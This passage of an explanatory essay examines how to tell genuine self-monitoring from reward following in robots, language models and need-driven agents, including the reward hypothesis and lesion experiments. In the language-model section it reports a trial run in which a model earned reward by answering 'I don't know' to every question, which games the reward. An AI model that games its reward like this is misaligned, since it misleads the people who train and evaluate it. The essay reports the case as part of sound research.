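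Transfer to new stimuli rules out the possibility that the robot has only memorised which photographs to pass on. For the dolphin, Hampton suggests moving to a new range of tones, such as distinguishing 3,100 hertz from tones of 2,200 to 3,099 hertz. A dolphin that had learned which frequencies to avoid would have to start again. But a more general rule, such as passing on blurred photographs, could still transfer to photographs of objects the robot has never seen. The experimenter therefore needs new photographs in which blur no longer predicts errors, such as sharp ones that are difficult for another reason.

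Researchers can test whether a response is a fixed habit by changing its rewards or the effort it requires. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes an experiment that varied the effort needed to look for hidden food. The researchers reasoned that a learned habit of looking should either stay the same or change equally whether or not the animal knew where the food was. Five of nine monkeys looked less when looking took more effort and they knew the food's location, but kept looking often when the location was ambiguous, though the effect was statistically significant in only three of the five.

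The robot's policy has to receive the payoffs as an input, or it cannot respond when they change without further training. The test should also use payoffs that never occurred in training, because otherwise the robot could have learned a separate cut-off for blur under each payoff.

A more direct test keeps the photograph the same and changes the robot's internal state, for example by adding noise to the activity of the vision network. A rule based directly on blur in the photograph would produce the same response as before, while a monitor of the vision network should detect the disturbance. If the robot chooses to pass more often, outside cues cannot explain the increase, because they have not changed. The noise must not reach the part of the robot that measures blur, or the test could not distinguish the two explanations.

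*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection in monkeys* describes a test of this kind, in which the time monkeys were willing to wait for a reward indicated their confidence. Normally, their waiting times were unrelated to how quickly they had responded. When the researchers disrupted an area at the front of the brain, the monkeys' confidence became less accurate, and their waiting times began to follow their response speed. The monkeys seem to have used their speed as a cue when the usual signal was impaired. Their metacognitive scores remained above zero, so the disruption did not completely remove their ability to monitor their own performance.

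The remaining control is an outside predictor that receives only the input. The experimenter trains a separate program on photographs and a record of which ones the robot mislabelled, then uses it to predict the robot's errors on new photographs. This program is a software version of Hampton's friend. If it predicts the errors as well as the robot's own confidence does, the robot's confidence is not evidence of private information.

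An outside predictor could match the robot's earlier type-2 AUROC of 0.70 just by rating every sharp image above every blurred one. To show that it was using more than blur, the robot would have to score higher or separate its errors from its correct labels within each set of images.

The outside predictor has to be reasonably capable, because a monitor could easily outperform a program that measures only average brightness. If the robot's vision network has no randomness, though, a powerful enough predictor could learn to simulate it and would then have all the information the monitor has. Outperforming a reasonably capable predictor is therefore good evidence of monitoring, but failing to outperform an extremely powerful one is not evidence against it.

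Suppose one robot passes because a photograph is blurred and another because its confidence is below 0.75, the break-even point for the current payoffs. The table gives the expected results, assuming that the second robot's monitor works in the new conditions and its control rule accounts for the payoffs.

| Test | Reward follower | Self-monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No training or reward during the test | Still passes on blurred photographs | Still passes when confidence is low |
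| New photographs, sharp but difficult | Labels them | Passes on those with low confidence |
| A wrong label costs 9 instead of 3 | Does not change until retrained | Also passes at confidences from 0.75 to 0.9 |
| Noise in the vision network, same photographs | Does not change | Passes more often |
| Outside predictor that sees only the photographs | Predicts errors as well as the robot's passes do | Predicts errors less well than the robot's confidence does |

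The first test gives the same result for both robots, so it is useful only alongside the others. A robot that monitors itself can still fail the transfer test if the new photographs cause mistakes that its monitor misses, as with the crate that looks like a charger.

### Training language models to report what they know

A recent experiment with language models shows how hard it is to exclude every outside cue. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked each model every trivia question in two separate conversations. In one, the model answered the question, and in the other, it said only "Yes" or "No" to whether it knew the answer. The model therefore could not base its "Yes" or "No" on an answer it had just written.

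The researchers then gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a report that matched the result, meaning "Yes" for a question it got right or "No" for one it got wrong. In a trial run that rewarded only matching reports, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made "No" the right report every time. It earned the reward without learning to tell which questions it could answer. Giving a separate point for correct answers removed the incentive to do this.

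Park and colleagues trained the model with an evolution strategy. In each of 750 rounds, they made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on 256 examples, and moved the original model's weights toward those of the higher-scoring copies. This let them reward a model for the relationship between its responses in two separate conversations.

The study measured metacognitive sensitivity with a version of d′ that compares how often the model answers "Yes" on questions it gets right with how often it does so on questions it gets wrong. This partly controls for a general tendency to answer "Yes". Gemini 3 Flash, tested without further training, gave reports that matched its results on 91 percent of questions. But it got 93 percent of the questions right and answered "Yes" on almost all of those. Its published rates imply that it also answered "Yes" on about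 88 percent of the questions it got wrong, and its d′ was only 0.68.

For the smallest model trained, Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93. The published rates imply that, both before and after training, it said "Yes" to about 58 percent of the questions it got right. For questions it got wrong, the rate fell from about 50 to 23 percent. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 42.9 to 41.9 percent, so easier questions or better answers cannot explain the improvement in d′. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, raised the same model's d′ to 0.70.

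Training for other goals did not produce the same result. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, a method that teaches models to refuse questions outside their knowledge, to an earlier version of the model. This greatly improved the score R-Tuning is designed to raise, but lowered d′ from 0.44 to −0.24. Training a larger Qwen model for calibration cut its calibration error from 73.3 to 2.1 percent, but raised d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. Park and colleagues' own method raised it to 1.02.

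The models were tested with a single prompt that was not used in training and allowed "I don't know" as an answer, to check whether the improvement depended on the format of the training questions. The share of questions that the model either answered correctly or appropriately said it could not answer rose from 52 to 65 percent for the 1.5B model and from 60 to 78 percent for the 3B model.

They also tested the models on other sets of questions without further training. These are the results for the 1.5B model:

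| Test questions | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the source of the training questions | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Questions in Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Grade-school science reasoning | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The improvement carried over well to some English trivia, but much less to other languages and reasoning. After training, the model also correctly answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions in each of the other languages.

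This transfer makes it unlikely that the model had memorised which TriviaQA questions to respond "Yes" to, but it could still have learned a general rule about difficulty. Questions about famous people are probably easier than questions about obscure ones in every trivia set, so a model could respond "Yes" to the ones about famous people without checking whether it could retrieve the answer. Like the robot's rule about blur, this rule would work with new questions and a new prompt.

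Park and colleagues therefore tested the 1.5B model on questions about invented events, where it could not rely on how famous a subject was. They trained it on the answers to half of these questions, then used only TriviaQA to train it to report whether it could answer a question. After the TriviaQA training, its d′ on the invented questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of questions on which its reports matched its results fell from 54 to 49 percent. The model had become better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it could not, but its overall tendency to say "Yes" or "No" suited these questions less well.

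This is their strongest control, but it does not rule out familiarity as a cue. The model got about half of the invented questions right, which suggests that the test included questions it had studied and questions it had not. If so, it could have said "Yes" because a question was familiar, without checking whether it knew the answer. Comparing its reports on questions it had studied equally often but learned only in some cases would help separate familiarity from knowledge.

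An outside predictor would be a useful addition to these controls. The model outputs "Yes" or "No" after receiving only the question, so a separate program could be given the same text. If a program trained on the model's past results predicted its errors as well as the model's own reports did, general question difficulty might explain those reports. Park and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results show that training made the model's reports more informative, even on questions outside the training set. They don't show how much of that improvement came from information about the model's own knowledge.

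### When reward produces a monitor

These reports can be a form of monitoring even though reward trained them. Reward following and self-monitoring differ in the information that controls the response, and reward can teach an agent to use either kind. Hampton argues that an animal's private assessment of its memory could control its behaviour by the same learning rules as a light in the test chamber. *Knowing Ourselves Together* similarly notes that disrupting the front of the brain can change metacognitive sensitivity in rodents and monkeys without changing task performance. This suggests that the animals process information about their own decisions, but they may have learned to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning.

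Whether reward encourages self-monitoring depends on how much an agent can earn by using outside cues alone. Suppose the robot is 90 percent accurate on 100 sharp photographs and 60 percent accurate on 100 blurred ones, and scores 1 point for a correct label and −3 for a wrong one. It earns nothing overall if it labels them all, and 60 points if it passes on every blurred photograph. With a perfect monitor, it would pass on only the 50 photographs it was going to get wrong, and earn 150. Training would therefore tend to favour an internal signal if the network can produce one. If the robot always got sharp photographs right and blurred ones wrong, passing on every blurred photograph would earn 100 points, the same as a perfect monitor, so reward would not encourage the robot to monitor itself.

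## Is arbitration anything more than maximising reward?

A foraging robot with a hot casing and a low battery stops in the shade for a minute and then drives to the charger. An engineer may describe this as arbitration between two needs, while a sceptic may say that the robot is only maximising reward. The sceptic could mean that the robot's behaviour maximises some number, that training with a reward produced this behaviour, or that the robot gives each action a single value and picks the highest. An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

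A robot can follow a fixed rule based on its thermometer and battery gauge without having been trained on rewards or computing values. Its behaviour still maximises a reward that an observer defines as 1 for every action that follows the rule and 0 for every other action. An observer can define such a reward for any fixed rule, so maximising one does not show how the robot settles a conflict.

An agent trained with reward does not necessarily compute values when it chooses, either. Engineers can use reward to train a network that outputs a probability for each action without estimating how much reward the action will bring. Conversely, a programmer can write a scoring formula by hand and have an untrained robot pick the action with the highest score. To find out how an agent arbitrates, we have to look at both its training and what it computes when it chooses.

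### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. This requires more than the trick with the invented reward, where the reward only has to fit one behaviour. For the hypothesis to be true, every goal must have a reward that ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the goal does.

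Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be possible. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences may belong to the agent or to its designer. A reward can express them if and only if they meet five conditions:

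- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the goal either favours one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a goal that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C.
- **Independence:** a goal that favours A over B still does so when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same alternative, C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
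- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. They guarantee a utility for each whole history, but a reward based on that utility might depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition allows a reward that depends only on the latest event:

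u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is an event, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is the discount on what follows. If plugging in brings a reward of 5, the discount is 0.9 and the rest of the history has a utility of 10, the total is 14.

An agent with needs can violate the fifth condition if its observations leave those needs out. Suppose the robot observes only its location, and its designer wants it to go to the shade after charging and to the charger after cooling. The designer's preference between the same two next steps reverses depending on what came before, and no discount from 0 to 1 can produce that reversal. Adding battery and temperature readings to the observations solves the problem, because charging at 10 percent and charging at 90 percent are then different events with different rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*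 (2021) had already proved that rewards of this kind cannot express every task in every environment. Bowling and colleagues trace one type of counterexample to a violation of the fifth condition.

Needs with hard limits can also violate independence. Suppose a designer wants the robot to collect as many objects as possible, provided that its average temperature stays within a limit. Plan A collects 2 objects and ends exactly at the limit. Plan B collects 4 but ends one degree above it, so the designer prefers A. Plan C collects nothing and ends one degree below the limit. Now let a coin toss decide between each plan and C. The gamble with A collects 1 object on average. The gamble with B collects 2, and its average temperature is exactly at the limit, so the designer prefers the gamble with B. Independence requires a designer who prefers A to B to prefer the gamble with A as well.

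A rule against any chance of overheating, however small, violates continuity, because no gamble that includes overheating can be as good as a safe plan. A designer can approximate the rule with a large penalty, but the robot will still accept a small risk if the reward is large enough. If the penalty for overheating is 500, a risk of one in a thousand lowers the expected reward by 0.5, and the robot will accept it to collect an object worth 1.

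Completeness requires that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or both are equally good, so it excludes goals under which some outcomes cannot be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject incomparable and incommensurable goals, meaning goals that we cannot rank against each other or measure on a common scale. The main issue in a recent argument about artificial feeling is whether an agent's needs are incommensurable in this sense.

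### An agent with three needs

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to keep a simulated body alive by meeting three distinct needs. Separate programs simulate the body and its surroundings, and the agent has no direct access to either. At each step, it receives a limited set of observations from these programs, has to infer the rest, and returns an action.

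The priority an agent gives a need depends on context as well as on the size of the deficit. The agent compares its needs with each other, with nearby opportunities, and with the needs and opportunities it expects later, then chooses the priority that most increases its confidence that it will survive. It selects a plan for meeting that need and adjusts the plan while carrying it out, by comparing the results with what it expected. Meanwhile, it handles the other needs with stereotyped plans whose confidence levels stay fixed. Solms and colleagues compare this to a lecturer with a filling bladder, who feels the need to urinate only when the lecture ends, unless the need becomes too acute.

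The design uses active inference, a framework in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its situation and chooses plans with low expected free energy. In its standard form, this quantity is:

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected preference score)

The preference score is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose one plan has an expected score of 6 and an information gain of 1, while another has a score of 5 and a gain of 3. Expected free energy is the negative of their sum, so it is −7 for the first plan and −8 for the second. The agent chooses the plan with the lower value, which is the second, even though it is less rewarding.

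This is monitoring in a limited sense, because the information gain is a number about the agent's own beliefs. Solms and colleagues go further and describe the agent as constantly probing its confidence in its plans, but they add in a footnote that it changes its plans in response to new observations, not because it represents its own uncertainty. The agent has no separate signal that predicts whether a decision is right, as Phua's confidence output does.

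The numbers cited are for an early version of the architecture, which *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) tested on a 10 by 10 grid containing food, water and a place to sleep. The three resources moved with the season, which had a 5 percent chance of changing at each step. The agent could see the season only from a hill in the middle of the grid, and it had to learn where each resource was in each season. It died if it went more than 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep.

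An empty cell was worth −1, and a resource was worth the number of steps since the agent had last obtained it, so food was worth 15 after 15 steps without it. Going over any limit brought a penalty of −500. Hodson and colleagues call this formula a reward function.

Four planners each completed up to 2,000 simulated series of trials, with up to 100 steps per trial. By the fortieth trial, the new planner survived for an average of 40.8 steps. Its parent algorithm, which does not anticipate how future observations will change its model, survived for 37.7. A Bayesian reinforcement learner survived for 30.3 steps, or 27.6 with a bonus for exploring. When the planners already knew the environment, the Bayesian learner did better than the parent algorithm, probably because the parent algorithm still made trips to the hill for information it needed less.

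These results concern the value of information, not how the agent settles conflicts between needs. The planners differed in how they learned and explored, but the experiment did not vary how they weighed food against water. The agent also read its three need levels exactly, whereas inference about needs is central to the later argument about feeling. Hodson and colleagues suggest studying uncertain needs in future work. They also found that early mistakes about where resources were could become entrenched, and propose giving the agent a way to represent and revise its confidence in its beliefs.

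### Can an agent add up its needs?

Solms and colleagues argue that an organism cannot add its needs together. If 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation added up to 16/20 of "total need", an animal in a burning building could lower the total just by avoiding the flames and still suffocate.

The argument works against a simple weighted sum. Suppose an animal's needs for cooling and for air each run from 0 to 10, and 10 is fatal. An animal with both needs at 6 has a total of 12, while one that has suffocated but has no need for cooling has a total of 10. An animal that minimised the total would therefore prefer to suffocate. Counting the need for air three times would correct this case, because the totals become 24 and 30, but the animal would then prefer to die of overheating, which has a total of 10. No choice of weights avoids both errors.

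A convex formula, in which each further unit of deficit counts for more than the last, can stop two moderate needs from outweighing one fatal need. If the creature squares each deficit before adding, two needs at 6 give 72, while one at the fatal level of 10 gives 100. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward works on the same principle, which is why it favours relief of the larger deficit. Squares aren't always enough, since two needs at 8 give 128. Fourth powers correct that case but fail when both needs are at 9. A designer can cover all these cases by adding a large penalty for reaching 10, as Hodson and colleagues did for their agent's time limits.

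Solms and colleagues also argue that needs differ in kind, as weight differs from height, and not only in amount. But a formula can combine quantities that differ in kind. The body mass index, for example, divides weight by the square of height to give a single number.

In a footnote, they accept that an agent must finally compare its plans by a single criterion, which for their agent is expected free energy. They object to combining the needs too early, because a total hides limits that the agent must not cross and trade-offs that depend on context. This is a reasonable point about design, since a robot cannot work out from a total of 12 whether to look for shade or a charger. However, a reinforcement learner can also receive its battery level and temperature as separate inputs and still learn from one combined reward, so keeping needs distinct in the agent's model does not separate arbitration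 from reward maximisation.

Active inference differs more substantially from reward maximisation in the value it places on information, but Hodson and colleagues cite work showing that it agrees with Bayesian reinforcement learning once its exploration drives are removed. Having goals that come from inside the agent also makes little difference. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, point out that agents with internal rewards, such as a reward for novelty, still learn to maximise one number, which may combine several sources.

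### Places that predict relief without supplying it

An animal that finds food in one place will spend more time there, and ordinary learning can explain why. Animals also come to prefer places where they have received drugs such as cocaine or morphine, which meet no nutritional need. This is called hedonic place preference, and researchers have found it even in zebrafish. At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness, the invited experts chose it in an informal poll as the test that gives the most compelling evidence of consciousness.

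Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass an artificial version of the test. The experimenter would give the agent sensory signals that used to lead reliably to relief of one need but no longer do. The agent would infer from these signals that it had an opportunity to meet the need. It would then prioritise that need and keep returning to the place where it received them, leaving only when the unmet need had grown enough to outweigh the misleading signals. The researchers call these "putative results" and do not report running the test.

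A simple habit learner would also return to such a place for a while. Suppose it has learned a value of 10 for the place and has a learning rate of 0.1, and it could instead go somewhere worth 3. Each visit without relief lowers the stored value by a tenth, so the learner makes 12 such visits before it prefers the alternative. A positive result would therefore not show that the agent was arbitrating between inferred needs.

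The proposed test also does not quite match the drug experiments. A zebrafish has never got food from cocaine, whereas the agent's signals have predicted real relief before. A closer match would be a substance that made the agent's internal readings show less hunger without supplying energy. Such a substance could not have worked on the version that Hodson and colleagues tested, because that version read its need levels exactly.

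To test the arbitration itself, an experimenter could make the readings of one need noisier without changing their average, while keeping the agent's environment the same. If confidence about needs affects their priority, the agent's choices should change. The experimenter would also need to test a reinforcement learner given the same observations, since one with a memory might develop a similar response to noisy readings.

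### A hand-written score

*ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) describes another recent agent, which computes a single value for each action without having been trained on a reward. Sanyal built the agent from a Request Confirmation Network (ReCoN), in which each node represents a step in a script and sends requests to the nodes below it, including sensors, to confirm that the step has succeeded. Sanyal then added a feedback loop based on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's idea of an ipsundrum, a response to a sensation that feeds back and prolongs the sensation.

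The strength of the loop is:

α = d + (1 − d) × k

Here d is the share of its activity that the loop keeps at each step, and k is the combined strength of the feedback. If d is 0.9 and there is no feedback, α is 0.9 and a disturbance takes about 7 steps to fall by half. Increasing k to 0.5 raises α to 0.95, and the disturbance then takes about 14 steps to fall by half.

Sanyal compared three versions of the agent, all with fixed parameters and no learning. The first was the plain network, the second added the loop, and the third added an "affect" module as well. This module tracks a simple energy budget and produces two numbers: valence, which is high when the budget is close to its set value, and arousal, which rises with prediction errors and demands on the budget.

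Each version simulates the results of its possible actions a few steps ahead and scores them. In the affect version, the score adds 2.0 times the predicted valence and subtracts 1.2 times the predicted arousal, 0.8 times the strength of the sensation and 0.4 times the distance of the budget from its set value. It also includes terms for novelty, progress towards a goal and hazards, and a penalty for acting. Sanyal chose the weights that settle any conflict between these terms.

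Sanyal ran 20 simulations of each version for the main tests. In one test, the agent crossed a grid with hazards. In another, it touched a hazard once. Sanyal then removed the hazard, held the agent in a safe place and recorded the actions it planned over the next 200 steps. He also disabled the loop partway through some runs and measured how much this reduced the sensation that remained afterwards.

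| Result | Plain network | With loop | With loop and affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard contacts while crossing the grid | 14.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Success in reaching the goal | 50% | 72% | 99% |
| Steps of planned caution after one hazard | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Fall in lingering sensation with the loop disabled | 0% | 20.3% | 27.9% |

When free to explore without a goal, the affect version stopped and looked around about 31 times in 200 steps, compared with about once for the others.

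The design accounts for much of the prolonged caution after a hazard, because the score penalises moving forward when arousal is high. Sanyal acknowledges that the experiment with the disabled loop is partly circular, because he built the loop to make sensations last. He treats it mainly as a check that the program works as intended. The comparison between versions is more informative, since the loop alone prolonged the sensation but not the caution.

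The last test concerned what Humphrey calls qualiaphilia, a liking for sensory experience for its own sake. The agent chose between two equally safe routes to a goal, one scenic and one dull, after Sanyal had made one or both familiar. For the two versions without affect, making the dull route familiar instead of the scenic one raised the share of scenic choices by 0.07. For the affect version the change was 0.01, which Sanyal interprets as a stable preference. But the 95 percent interval for the 0.07 runs from −0.02 to 0.16, so novelty may have had no effect on the versions without affect. The interval for the affect version lies entirely within that range.

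The preference comes from the scoring formula. At the fork, the affect version predicted a valence of 0.91 for the scenic turn and 0.88 for the dull one, and arousal of 0.24 and 0.32. Multiplying the differences by their weights gives the scenic turn an advantage of about 0.16. The scenic turn could not gain this advantage in the other versions, because Sanyal set all pleasant input to zero when the affect module was off. He accepts that the agent's preference reflects the value his design assigns to scenery, not an interest in sensation for its own sake.

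### Control that passes between chess routines

*Hector* (Paulander, 2026) uses a ReCoN to play simple chess endgames. One part of the network handles a king and pawn against a lone king, where the aim is to promote the pawn to a queen by advancing it to the last rank. Another handles a king and queen against a lone king, where the aim is checkmate. Hector takes its move from whichever part is most active.

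When the pawn becomes a queen, the signal indicating that the pawn routine applies drops to 0 and the one for the queen routine rises to 1, so the next move comes from the queen routine. Paulander reports that this handover succeeded every time and took one move, although he does not state how many games he tested. He describes it as reallocating control by global context "rather than local reward signals", without a separate program to track the phase of the game.

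The handover does not use reward, since Hector selects a routine by its activity rather than by expected reward. But reward shapes the network beforehand. Hector learns from wins and losses, adjusting its connections within each game and consolidating the changes across games.

This case also involves little conflict. After promotion there is no pawn on the board, so the pawn routine no longer applies. A rule that counted the pieces would switch routines just as promptly. A harder test would use positions in which both routines applied and favoured different moves, such as those with a queen and a second pawn.

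Paulander also reports that Hector won 97.0 percent of its pawn endgames against an opponent that moved at random. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, won 26.3 percent after 50,000 moves of training and 35.9 percent after 200,000. Hector trained on a sequence of positions from easy to hard, while the PPO agents trained only on positions from a late stage of that sequence. The figures come from single runs. In the environment Paulander describes, a game ends when the pawn is promoted, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of the handover.

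### What the builders claim about feeling and consciousness

Of the three groups of builders, only Solms and colleagues argue that their design could give an agent feelings. In their account, a feeling is a state that is good or bad for the agent, differs in kind from its other needs, and takes priority over them at that moment. An agent that has such states and can only infer the condition of its body would, they argue, have its own point of view. They suggest that it might also experience something like free will, because its choices would seem uncertain to it even though its program is deterministic.

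They anticipate the objection that the place-preference test would only show that an experimenter can hijack the agent's reward signal. They reply that we could describe human addiction the same way, and that nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so the evidence must therefore come from the mechanism. They accept that passing the test would not be enough, since an agent without feelings could pass it with a faulty sensor.

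Examining an agent's mechanism still leaves open whether it feels anything. A phone estimates its remaining charge from imperfect measurements, and it could rank charging against cooling according to the estimates and their uncertainty. It would have limited access to its own state, distinct needs and a changing priority, but few people would conclude that it felt anything. Solms and colleagues can answer that such a phone would have a very simple feeling, or that it lacks some further feature of their agent. The first answer relies on their definition of feeling, which is the point in dispute, and the second requires them to say which feature matters and why. They cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who accepts that a being with all the functions of feeling but no experience is logically impossible, but philosophers who think such a being is possible would not accept that the functions imply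 experience.

Sanyal concludes that simple programs can easily produce behaviour that resembles proposed signs of consciousness, and recommends that researchers also inspect an agent's mechanism and disable its parts. His own agent's mechanism is fully open to inspection, and disabling the loop has the expected effect, yet he does not claim that his agents are conscious or count these results as evidence of consciousness. Such experiments can identify which component produces a behaviour, but researchers still need a theory of consciousness to judge whether that component matters.

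Paulander also declines to claim that Hector has conscious experience, but he argues that passing control between internal models is a minimum requirement for deliberative agency, and that Hector has features central to several theories of consciousness. One is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised processes at once. In Hector, both chess routines can read the whole board. But two unrelated programs that read the same file also share information, so this feature is too easy to build to be much evidence of the global access the theory describes.

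## What happens when the monitor is removed from a trained agent?

To find out whether the foraging robot's confidence depends on a particular component, an engineer can disable that component and test the robot again. AI researchers call this a lesion, a neuroscience term they also use for deliberately removing or scrambling part of a network. Lesions in software are more precise than those in brains because the engineer can disable exactly one component. The engineer can also show the robot the same photographs as before and then undo the damage.

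Suppose the robot labels 88 percent of the photographs correctly with or without the component, but its confidence separates correct labels from errors only when the component is working. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation. A double dissociation also requires a second lesion that makes the labels less accurate but leaves confidence still able to separate correct labels from errors. Without that second result, confidence may just be the more fragile of two abilities that depend on the same parts.

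Removing a component from a trained agent is different from training an agent without it. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), an agent learned to use an extra resource to keep a rough record of where its attention was. An agent trained without the resource performed poorly, which suggests that the resource helps with learning the task. Removing a component after training tests what the trained agent relies on, but the agent can also fail simply because the rest of the network had adapted to having that component.

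### Zeros, noise and shuffled values

The simplest lesion sets all of a component's outputs to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a unit in the robot's monitor is at 3 when a label is correct and at 1 when it is wrong. Setting the unit to 0 gives later layers a stronger sign of an error than 1 does, so the robot may lose confidence in every label. Setting it to 2 would remove the difference between correct and wrong labels while staying within the normal range. In the terms of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zeroing removes both a component's average output and the part that varies with the input, while replacing the output with its average removes only the part that varies.

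An experimenter can also replace the monitor's outputs with random noise, which keeps the pathway active but removes any information about the current photograph. The random values may still be unlike anything the network encountered in training. Permuting avoids part of this problem by shuffling real values. For example, the network can receive the output that the monitor produced for a different photograph. Shuffling the units within a single output is more disruptive, because it puts real values in an unfamiliar arrangement.

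Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place such lesions on a single scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The scale λ compares a unit's values on two matched inputs, such as a true statement and a false one. The midpoint of the two values is m, the value the experimenter imposes is v, and Δ is the unit's value on the other input minus its value on the present one. The signal is intact at λ = 1 and gone at λ = 0, and at λ = −1 the unit has the value it would have on the other input. For the robot's unit on a correct label, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so zeroing the unit gives λ = −2, which means the lesion reverses the signal and doubles its size.

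A lesion can also understate a component's importance. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream components in four language models and found that 52 of them counteracted the signal under study, even before any lesion. Weakening the signal also weakens this counteraction, so the model's behaviour partly survives and the network appears to repair itself. Sometimes later processing does rebuild what a lesion removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that removing one direction of activity from the second pass of a model that reuses its layers left all 42 of its answers intact, while removing ten directions left only 6.

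When a lesion changes behaviour, it may have caused a new malfunction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push internal activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if later layers are insensitive to the change, but it can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The same result from several kinds of lesion is therefore better evidence than a result from only one.

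### Removing Phua's self-model

Phua lesioned the gridworld agent described earlier, which reports a noisy cue and uses a self-model to rate its confidence. The agent holds the cue in a shared workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each.

Phua trained 20 agents separately, each with a different random seed, which sets the random choices in training. The training used 4,000 episodes of up to 32 steps, with the solver program's actions as targets. Phua kept only the agents that matched the solver on more than 95 percent of the steps in new episodes.

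Phua then tested each trained agent with its self-model intact and with the self-model's output set to zero, without retraining or rewiring anything. These are the averages:

| Measure | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| First-order accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when the agent was more accurate | About 0.54 on every trial |

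Phua calls the result a synthetic analogue of blindsight, because the agent still responds correctly to the cue but can no longer tell when it is right. It also fits higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the study concerns only the functions these theories describe.

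The lesion would have had a much smaller effect on winnings than on AUROC. A confidence of 0.54 is above the betting threshold of 0.5, so the lesioned agent bets almost every time. With 88.2 percent accuracy and a +1/−1 payoff, it earns about 0.76 per trial. In a related test, intact agents declined only 4.4 percent of bets. Even if they would have lost all of those bets, declining them would have added only about 0.04 per trial.

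### What the wiring guaranteed

The confidence output's only input is the self-model's 64 numbers. When they are all zero, the output is the same on every trial, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The action policy does not use the self-model in this experiment, so removing the self-model could not reduce accuracy. The 0.3 percentage point difference in accuracy probably comes from variation between test runs.

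An engineer could have predicted both results before training from how the agent's parts were connected, so the lesion, like Sanyal's feedback loop, mainly confirms that the program works as designed. Phua reports a 95 percent interval of 0.38 to 0.45 for the fall in AUROC, but the lesioned score was always 0.5, so the interval reflects only variation in the intact agents' scores.

The AUROC also fell to about 0.50 when Phua replaced the self-model's output with noise or permuted it. The drop therefore does not depend on setting the output to zero, and an active pathway is not enough to keep the AUROC above chance. However, these results also follow largely from the wiring, because values unrelated to the current trial cannot indicate whether the current decision is right.

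The agent may still have information about its own accuracy after the lesion. The policy still scores each action, and a large gap between the scores for the two zones might still predict correct decisions. An experimenter could test this by calculating another AUROC from the gap. If that AUROC stayed high, the lesion would have disconnected the agent's confidence report without removing the information behind it.

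Several other findings did depend on what the agents learned. The wiring allowed the self-model to support accurate confidence, but it did not ensure an AUROC of 0.92. In one agent, training did not produce accurate confidence, and the AUROC was about 0.5 even with the self-model intact. Phua found almost no information about correctness in that agent's workspace, although a simple linear predictor on the workspace still did better than the self-model. Phua suggests that the self-model amplifies strong signals and loses weak ones, which may be right but is based on a single agent.

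The self-model also learned to select useful information. Its 64 outputs varied along only about two independent dimensions, and these predicted correctness better than the output of a standard compression method that keeps whatever varies most, by 5.1 percent in AUROC.

Phua next tested an intact self-model with the workspace switched off. The average AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.86 for intact agents, and the agents declined 13.6 percent of bets. The self-model could have retained some sensitivity, because it still received the agent's recurrent memory, action scores and measures of uncertainty. It could also have become overconfident, because nothing in the workspace contradicted its decisions. Neither happened. The score for intact agents was 0.86 here rather than 0.92 because Phua assigned 0.50 to a few agents that made no errors and so had no defined AUROC.

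This result is harder to interpret than that of the self-model lesion, because the policy also depends on the workspace. With the workspace off, the agent was probably guessing, so the self-model had little to detect. Neither lesion reduced accuracy while leaving metacognitive sensitivity intact, which a double dissociation would require, although Phua describes the overall pattern as one.

### Removing the workspace

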